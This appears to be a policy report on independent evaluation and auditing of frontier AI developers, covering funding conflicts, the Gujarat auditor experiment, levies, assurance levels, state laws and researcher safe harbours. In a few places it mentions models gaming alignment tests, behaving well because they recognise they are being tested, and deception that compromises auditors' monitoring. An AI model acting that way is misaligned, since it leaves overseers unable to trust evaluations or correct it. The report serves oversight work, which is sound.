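The answer depends partly on how serious the catastrophic risks are. Testing for loss of control has hardly been a fringe interest since the Hugging Face breach. But an evaluator's views can affect which harms it studies, and readers cannot correct for this by checking each test's accuracy. Correcting for it would require evaluators with different concerns to choose some of the tests.

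### Do evaluations lend developers credibility?

The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer benefits when a respected organisation examines its model, even briefly. Someone who sees METR's name in a system card may assume METR approved the release, without knowing that it had limited access and no say in the decision.

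METR tried to discourage this assumption in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test.

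If Cotra is right, a favourable evaluation may reassure people more than it should, even when the evaluator is completely independent. Apollo's four claims about subversion are meant to give evaluators something more definite to test, though the methods for testing them are still new.

Companies can also quote a mixed report selectively. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In talks with investors, Anthropic could cite METR's agreement that the risk was low and leave out its doubts about the early warning threshold.

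Refusing to evaluate would deny developers this benefit, but it would leave the public with only the companies' own tests. An evaluator probably does more good by taking part if it can publish its criticisms and the limits of its evaluation alongside its conclusion. The case for refusing is much stronger when the developer can mention the evaluation in public but prevent the evaluator from explaining how little it could check.

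### FrontierMath and METR's October review

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is the clearest known case of an evaluator disclosing a developer's funding late. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had supported its creation. It acknowledged the support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI was involved.

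Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the online forum LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around when o3 launched. He acknowledged that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would hold back the solutions to 50 of them.

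OpenAI's access could have given its models an advantage over competitors, and readers could not take this into account when they first saw the benchmark. The contract was especially damaging because it restricted the disclosure people needed to judge the conflict. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI changed a result because of OpenAI's funding.

In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure reported by OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the model, the computing budget and the problems may all have differed. But Epoch AI did publish a score much less flattering to OpenAI, so the episode is only weak evidence that payment biases measurements, though it is strong evidence that payment can compromise disclosure.

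METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is the best example of an evaluator criticising a company it depends on. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and METR relied on Anthropic for free tokens and new access. Jurkovic and colleagues still called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. After Anthropic commented on the draft, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but kept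 its conclusions.

This shows that dependence on access does not always silence an evaluator, but not how often it does. Anthropic may have allowed publication partly because METR agreed with its main conclusion, and because a veto would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just after it had promised more openness. Readers also cannot see reviews that a company vetoed or criticisms that an evaluator decided not to write down. METR also has an incentive to criticise developers, because its donors value independence and a critical report demonstrates it.

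### How far the comparison with drug research holds

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices with different sponsors. The table shows how often industry-sponsored studies had each feature, relative to other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

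| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry studies did. The result for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The last row suggests that industry studies were also more likely to have conclusions that their results did not fully support.

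Poor technique did not explain the difference. The industry studies were no worse on standard measures of quality, and more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A company can instead get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by publishing only its better studies. AI developers have similar opportunities when they choose which version of a model to supply, which risks an evaluator will study and which findings it may publish.

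The comparison fits developers' internal tests best, because a drug company often designs and runs the study it sponsors, much as an AI developer designs and runs its own evaluations. METR chooses many of its methods and takes no company money, so we cannot infer from the Cochrane figures how biased its reports are. The figures do show that careful methods do not rule out an influence from funding.

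A favourable result is also harder to define for AI than for drugs. A drug company wants its drug to work and to be safe, and researchers measure these separately. An AI developer may want its model to seem very good at finding software flaws but unlikely to help a criminal exploit them. A high hacking score can then help sales but raise safety concerns, so a financial tie might push an estimate either up or down.

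### What data would show bias

Simply counting favourable and unfavourable reports would not be enough to show whether financial ties bias evaluators, partly because there are too few reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the Cochrane result on effectiveness, researchers would need about 210 evaluations with a financial tie and 210 without one, assuming that half of those without a tie were favourable. The 75 system cards in the funding study contained only about 166 outside evaluations. Even if these were split evenly between the two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 50% favourable against 72%.

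Such a count could also mislead. Evaluators that a developer invites usually have better access than uninvited ones, so they should find more problems. If both groups reported the same number, the invited evaluators might have missed some problems or left them out of their reports. Differences between the models tested would make the comparison even harder to interpret.

A better test would have several evaluators with different ties to the developer examine the same model, with the same access and time. They would need to record their tasks and thresholds for concern before starting, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. If the evaluators with closer ties repeatedly reached milder conclusions from similar results, that would be good evidence of bias.

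Researchers could also test judgement separately by giving experts identical transcripts of a model's behaviour and randomly varying the company named on them. If experts with ties to OpenAI judged the same behaviour more leniently when it was labelled as OpenAI's, the difference could not come from the model. This test would be fairly cheap and could also reveal a bias against competitors.

Developers' review of drafts and evaluators' need for renewed access may bias evaluators, but most of the records that would show this are private. Evaluators could deposit each draft with a trusted third party before the developer sees it, so that researchers could later compare it with the published version and count the changes that helped the company. Developers and evaluators could also register every assessment when it begins, including any that they later cancel or never publish. With several years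 of these records, researchers could check whether evaluators that published serious criticism were less likely to get access to the next model.

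## Who else could pay evaluators and choose them?

Every outside evaluation involves three decisions: who pays for it, who selects the evaluator, and what the evaluator examines. Developers often make all three, but they don't have to. For example, METR refuses company money, and its donors pay for its work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic still chose to admit METR and can limit what it sees.

There appears to be no experiment on how these decisions affect AI evaluators. The best evidence comes from pollution auditors in India.

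### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have an annual audit. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

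When independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements of airborne particles under the old system, they found that 59% of the factories they checked were over the legal limit. The auditors had reported only 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, often placing them just below the limit.

Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The system already had rules to prevent bad audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate for false reports. They also could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

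The researchers randomly placed about half of the factories in a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks:** Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
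- **Incentive pay:** In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

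The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% drop. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when incentive pay began, which suggests that incentive pay had some effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors paid from a central pool can still win work by being lenient if the factory chooses them, and auditors assigned by a regulator cannot afford to take the measurements if it pays them too little.

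Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and factories pay a fixed fee. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price. The experiment did not test this payment arrangement, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool themselves.

### What may not transfer to AI

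Engineers can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but AI evaluations often have no correct answer to check against, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeat checks could still catch an evaluator that skipped tests or misreported scores, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available. Incentive pay would be much riskier, because an evaluator paid for agreeing with a second evaluator could lose money for finding a danger that the other had missed.

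Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing similar work. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risk, so assigning it to test for scheming would make no sense. A regulator could choose at random from the evaluators qualified in each subject, but some subjects might have only one or two. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, and this would suit AI.

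The factories had good reason to fear an accurate report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. AI evaluators' reports usually have no such consequences, so more honest reports might not change how developers behave.

A new payment system would not make reluctant companies take part, either. More than a quarter of the factories filed no audit report in the first year, and the share was similar under both systems.

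The gain in honesty would probably also be smaller in AI, because auditors in Gujarat were fabricating readings on a large scale and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The experiment is still strong evidence that certificates and rotation are not enough to keep auditors honest when the company being audited can choose its auditor.

Reform in Gujarat also had an unusual amount of support. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, attributes the later policy change partly to broad agreement among factories, auditors and others that the old audits did not work. AI developers have not reached that kind of agreement, although Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its evaluators directly.

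### Four ways to move the decisions

A pooled fund, a compulsory levy, public funding and a private auditing market would each move different decisions away from the developer.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | The fund and the evaluator |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A body named in the law | That body and the evaluator |
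| Public funding | Taxpayers | The government | The government or its evaluator |
| Private auditing market | Developers, except at the highest levels | Usually the developer | The auditor, using common standards |

#### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would grow as companies spent more on AI.

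An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors, require them to have good security and experience of red teaming, and limit how long each could work with one company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Gujarat's old system had a rotation rule too, but each factory still chose its next auditor. Rotation should work better when the fund chooses the assessor, because it could not win its next assignment by pleasing the company.

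The nonprofit would control the money, so its independence would be very important. The AI Safety Fund's first manager was independent, and Koivula and Tlaie cite it as a precedent, but the developers' own Frontier Model Forum has since taken over that fund. A new fund would need rules on who could replace its manager.

A company could leave a voluntary fund after an unwelcome report. If five companies contributed equally, each departure would remove a fifth of the original income. A reserve covering a year or two of assessments would limit the damage. A company could also keep paying but refuse to admit the assessor the fund chose, so members would need to agree on access before joining.

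Another weakness of the contribution formula is that it favours developers that rent their computing from cloud companies. They have less capital spending than developers that build their own data centres, so they would pay less into the fund for the same amount of testing, even if their models were equally capable.

#### A compulsory levy

A levy would work like a pooled fund that companies could not leave. Suppose a government charged each developer 0.1% of its revenue. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's recent revenue, projected over a full year, was about $50 billion. At that level of revenue, OpenAI would owe about $50 million a year.

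That is about six times what METR spent in 2024 and five times the initial size of the AI Safety Fund. It almost equals the $50.1 million in donations that Epoch AI has listed since 2022. However, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so the sum would not be unprecedented, and the levy's main benefit would be steady income. The sum is also only an eighth of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest.

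A smaller developer with $500 million in revenue would owe $500,000, which might pay for a few weeks of outside testing but not for a team working inside the company all year. If each company's payment covered only its own evaluation, a small developer with a dangerous model would get very little scrutiny, so the levy money would have to be pooled and spent according to risk.

A levy law would have to specify who controls the money. A regulator could enforce access to the models, but ministers might influence which evaluators it chose. An independent board would be less exposed to political influence, though developers would probably lobby for seats on it. A legislature could also cut the levy's rate or spend the revenue on something else.

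Revenue is an imperfect measure of risk too. A company that gives away a powerful open-weight model, or uses a new model only internally, may earn nothing from it. A minimum charge for training a model above a certain size would help. Governments would also struggle to collect from foreign developers that do little business in their country.

#### Direct public funding

A government can free evaluators from needing a developer's money by employing them itself, as Britain and the United States do, or by giving grants to independent ones, as UK AISI does for METR.

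A government that controls an evaluator's budget may not welcome a critical report if it wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or if it buys their models for its armed forces. It can also cut the budget or change the evaluator's priorities after an election. Funding for several years at a time would help, especially if a board outside the ministry chose which tests to run.

Public evaluators may struggle to match METR's salaries, let alone developers'. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI has reportedly had difficulty getting it from OpenAI and Anthropic.

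#### A private auditing market

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market of private auditors, both companies and nonprofits. The auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims and compare their practices with common standards. Brundage and four co-authors work at AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing.

Audits would cover the company as a whole, because a test of one product can be accurate but misleading. For example, the public version of a model might be well protected while customers use another version with fewer safeguards. The company might also relax a system's filters after an auditor approves it, or protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

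The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal information | Differences between policy and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
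| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Also safety cases, test logs and incident records, with interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Models' internal workings and any company system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

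Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if enough investment began soon. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and internal documents, but it covered only one question, and Anthropic could decline METR's requests.

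At these prices, a $50 million levy would pay for at least 83 AAL-1 audits or up to 50 AAL-2 audits. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, the levy would pay for ten.

At the two lower levels, the developer could choose and pay its auditor, which is uncomfortably close to Gujarat's old system. If two auditors offered the same certificate, a developer would have an incentive to hire the cheaper or more lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. AAL-2 auditors would also need income from more than one source.

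From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The private market would therefore still need a pooled fund, a levy or public money for the audits that provide the most assurance. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed, but they expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement.

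Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI co-wrote the paper, and all four organisations could benefit from more demand for audits. Their proposal could still be right, and it also calls for a body that could take away an auditor's accreditation. But developers and the public have different interests from auditors, so they should have a say in how many audits the rules require and how much those audits cost.

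### How the law creates demand

Voluntary pledges let a developer decide each year how much outside evaluation it wants. A legal duty to get an outside evaluation every year makes it easier for an evaluator to hire permanent staff, because developers will need evaluations even after a critical report. But the developer it criticised may still be able to hire a different evaluator.

#### Illinois

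Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of any American state. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

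According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the developer hires a qualified auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether it has complied with its frontier AI framework, the document that sets out its safety practices. A summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days, and must also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

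The developer therefore still pays and selects the auditor. The law sets the scope, but the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. A company that promises to "consider" outside tests could pass more easily than one that promises a particular test before every release. Illinois could fix this by setting minimum requirements for the framework, or by letting auditors report whether it is adequate.

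The penalties are small relative to what the largest companies earn. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which OpenAI currently earns in about ten minutes, and later violations up to $3 million. For a company that size, the embarrassment of missing a required audit would probably matter more than the fine.

The law may not create much business either. If it applied to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, seven audits a year at AAL-2 prices would bring in about $7 million, less than METR spent in 2024. The Illinois audits could cost less than AAL-2 audits if auditors mainly reviewed documents. They could give several evaluators a dependable part of their income, but could not support the whole field.

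#### California and New York

Latham & Watkins notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no equivalent audit requirement. Both are law, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) also lists a later amendment to the RAISE Act as enacted. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the two laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

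These laws may still create some demand, because a company that must describe its safety practices publicly might want an outside test to support the description. But it can stop commissioning tests at any time. New York or California could add an audit duty fairly easily, because the Illinois law closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If all three states accepted the same audit, developers would avoid paying three times for similar work, though evaluators would gain less business.

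#### The European Union

The EU's voluntary code of practice requires independent assessments in certain situations. It allows exceptions when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and cannot find any, or when the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that the developer has already assessed. Koivula and Tlaie cite the code as a sign that regulators recognise the value of outside assessors.

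The first exception is sensible, because a company should not have to hire an incompetent evaluator. But it also lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the duty that was supposed to help the field grow. A public register of qualified evaluators and their availability would make it easier to check whether a company had seriously looked for one.

Under the code, the developer also chooses the evaluator and usually pays it. Regulators could change this without rewriting the technical requirements, for example by having the European AI Office assign an evaluator from a list.

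### Who decides which evaluators are qualified?

A requirement to be audited achieves little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. Several American states are therefore considering a system for officially approving "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would assess AI systems. Fathom, which developed this approach, has promoted it in several states.

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The audits covered are assessments of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

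The June version of SB 813, as CalMatters summarises it, gave California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these verifiers. The agency would hold working groups on standards and procedures, and the verifiers would have to report on their work each year. The August text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, appropriated no money, so the verifiers would presumably have to earn theirs from clients.

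The two laws could make auditors more trustworthy, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to hire one. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair concern for small evaluators, which could spend a lot of time applying for approval state by state. States could reduce this burden by recognising each other's approvals.

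Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a verification system is feasible, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A Minnesota bill would create a licence for verification organisations, and so would the Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

Members of the US House of Representatives have gone further in a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation*, 2026). According to the software company Airia, the draft would require audits by state-licensed verifiers and block states' own rules for developers for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, it could create nationwide demand for audits but suspend the Illinois duty. Evaluators preparing for 2028 cannot yet be sure which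 rules will apply.

#### What accreditation can and cannot fix

Accreditors can check whether an evaluator has the right skills, protects confidential information and manages conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. Under such a scheme, SecureBio could qualify to assess biological risk without showing that it can audit a company's whole security system. A lead auditor could bring in specialists for different parts of the work.

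They also propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It should also repeat some of each auditor's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, because accreditation shows only that an auditor could do good work when it applied.

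The entry requirements will be difficult to set. If they demand years of experience with frontier audits, only a few existing evaluators will qualify, and those evaluators can work together to keep newcomers out. If they require only a short course, developers will have plenty of auditors to choose from but little reason to trust them. A reasonable compromise would be to provisionally approve newcomers who work under an experienced lead auditor.

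### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

There may be enough people for a few moderate audits a year, but probably not for continuous audits of every large developer. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million and all of it went to salaries, it would fund about two and a half people for a year at the midpoint of METR's salary range for evaluation staff. Seven of these audits would need about 18 people, or half of METR's staff in August 2026. Seven AAL-3 audits at $5 million each would need almost 90.

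These figures come from the prices, so they are only a rough guide to the work involved. They also assume that staff can move between companies. If cooling-off periods prevent this, evaluators will need more people or will have to leave some idle between audits. METR's staff already have more requests than they can handle.

Illinois may find compliance auditors more easily than model evaluators. Accounting firms and product-testing companies know how to compare a company's records with its written policies, and could expand into AI quickly. But they might not be able to tell whether a test had brought out a model's full abilities, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. They could therefore confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without noticing that the tests were useless.

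The law could require audit teams to include specialists who repeat some of the developer's tests on the model itself. These audits would cost more and give evaluators such as METR and SecureBio more work, so governments would need to introduce the requirement gradually. For example, a regulator could at first require full model testing only for the two or three most capable developers, then extend it as more evaluators qualified.

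The Illinois deadline leaves just over a year to prepare. People who start training now could assist experienced auditors in January 2028, but few will be ready to lead an audit. Developers could help by agreeing to contracts in 2027, so that evaluators know how many people to hire before the first audits begin.

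## How could more organisations and countries take part?

Laws that require audits will mostly bring more work to the few evaluators that already exist. Nearly all of these are American or British, and most concentrate on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Academics and small groups do much of the work on other harms and other languages, usually with little money and no special access.

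### What a narrow field misses

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about seven kinds of social harm: biased output, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 from developers and 20 from both.

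The researchers scored how much detail the sources gave about each harm, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

The method probably exaggerates this gap. A developer's report scores zero for every harm it leaves out, but an outside paper about bias presumably loses no marks for ignoring carbon emissions. The outside papers had also passed peer review. The scores measure detail, so a thorough account of a badly designed test could still get a 3.

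Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly than developers did. They could do much less on emissions, costs and labour, because only developers have the data. About 8% of developers' release reports mentioned labour conditions, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them. Adding evaluators would not fill this gap unless developers disclosed more. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which outsiders would need to estimate its emissions.

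Developers' reporting on some harms has also become less detailed. The table gives average scores for the same quarter of each year.

| Third quarter of | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

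Some quarters include very few models, so a single quarter's figure means little. Environmental reporting has fallen sharply over several years. The trend for bias is less clear, because the average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then recovered. Reporting by individual companies has also declined. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

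Interviews with ten people who worked for developers suggest that this was often a choice. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because it has become a "touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### Protection for researchers who test without an invitation

Many of these harms appear in public models, which anyone can test, but a researcher who deliberately looks for harmful answers may break the company's terms of use. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, describes how rate limits and bot detection obstruct large tests through a website. Testing through an API is easier, but it may miss how the product behaves for a real user, because the website can add personal memory and extra safety filters. Researchers may therefore have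 to break the company's rules to test the product realistically.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing their accounts for such research. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, since it has an interest in the decision. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven leading developers examined for the proposal offered comprehensive protection.

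HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since published a standard version of such a promise. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and allow limited exceptions to their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if somebody else pursues a claim over the authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on Claude, it would not bind Anthropic. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement does not list any developer that has adopted the promise.

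It is unclear whether American law allows some of this research. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Companies' policies can be narrow too. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, defines good faith as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, so a study of how often Claude stereotypes people might not qualify.

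The EU's code of practice goes further. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, but the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. OpenAI's sample contract requires written approval for publication and sets no such deadline.

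The code's promise appears in a passage about evaluators a company has selected, so it may not protect someone who tests a model uninvited. The promise also binds only companies that choose to sign the code.

Developers can protect everyone else without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish explicit permission to test, provide a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. They oppose blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they had followed the conditions, because otherwise a criminal could claim to be doing research. This is probably the easiest way to widen participation, because it takes little of the developer's time and reveals no secrets. But it doesn't pay researchers or help them test a model before release.

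### Access programmes for academics

Some developers have given selected academics earlier access. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its next frontier models. They could develop new evaluations or build controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. OpenAI said the programme would not replace its formal testing.

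A programme like this can bring in specialists who would never start an evaluation company. But a single application deadline is hard for academics, who may need months to obtain a grant and ethical approval. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, but CyberScoop reports that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough time to try some prompts but not to develop and check a new test.

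The company also decides who gets access. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that giving permission only through selective programmes leaves some groups underrepresented. Researchers outside these programmes may avoid certain subjects for fear of losing their accounts or a future job at the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns more generally that evaluation on companies' terms reinforces a narrow, developer-centred purpose.

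A better programme would accept applications all year, publish its criteria and let an outside committee choose the researchers. Access that lasted two or three years would let a university team test successive models and train students.

### Shared software and reporting formats

New evaluators can save time by reusing existing tests. Canada's Vector Institute tested 11 models on 16 benchmarks and released the benchmarks and code (*State of Evaluation Study*, 2025). A university in another country could run the same tests on a newer model without writing its own software.

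Results from different groups are useful together only if readers can tell whether the groups measured the same thing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results and puts them in a common format. Each card combines information about the model, the benchmark and how the test was run. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to a particular version of that benchmark, MATH-500, and to the source of the result. The card also flags missing settings and disagreements between sources.

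The researchers applied the system to about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

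Small organisations could therefore do useful work just by repeating existing tests. A second result can reveal a mistake or an unusual setup, and it often needs no special access. The cards take most of their information from published sources automatically, so evaluators don't have to fill in another long form. But the system cannot recover unpublished details, so developers and evaluators would still have to release their settings.

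### Hiding the questions and the model

Evaluators can keep their questions private so that models don't train on them, but they normally have to send them to the developer's computers to test a closed model. The developer may promise not to keep them, and the evaluator has to trust that promise. This is a serious risk for a small group that has spent years on one good test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way for both sides to keep their secrets:

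1. The developer or the evaluator rents a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that is running, and both sides check that it matches what they agreed.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide some lines, but the hidden code may use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
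5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

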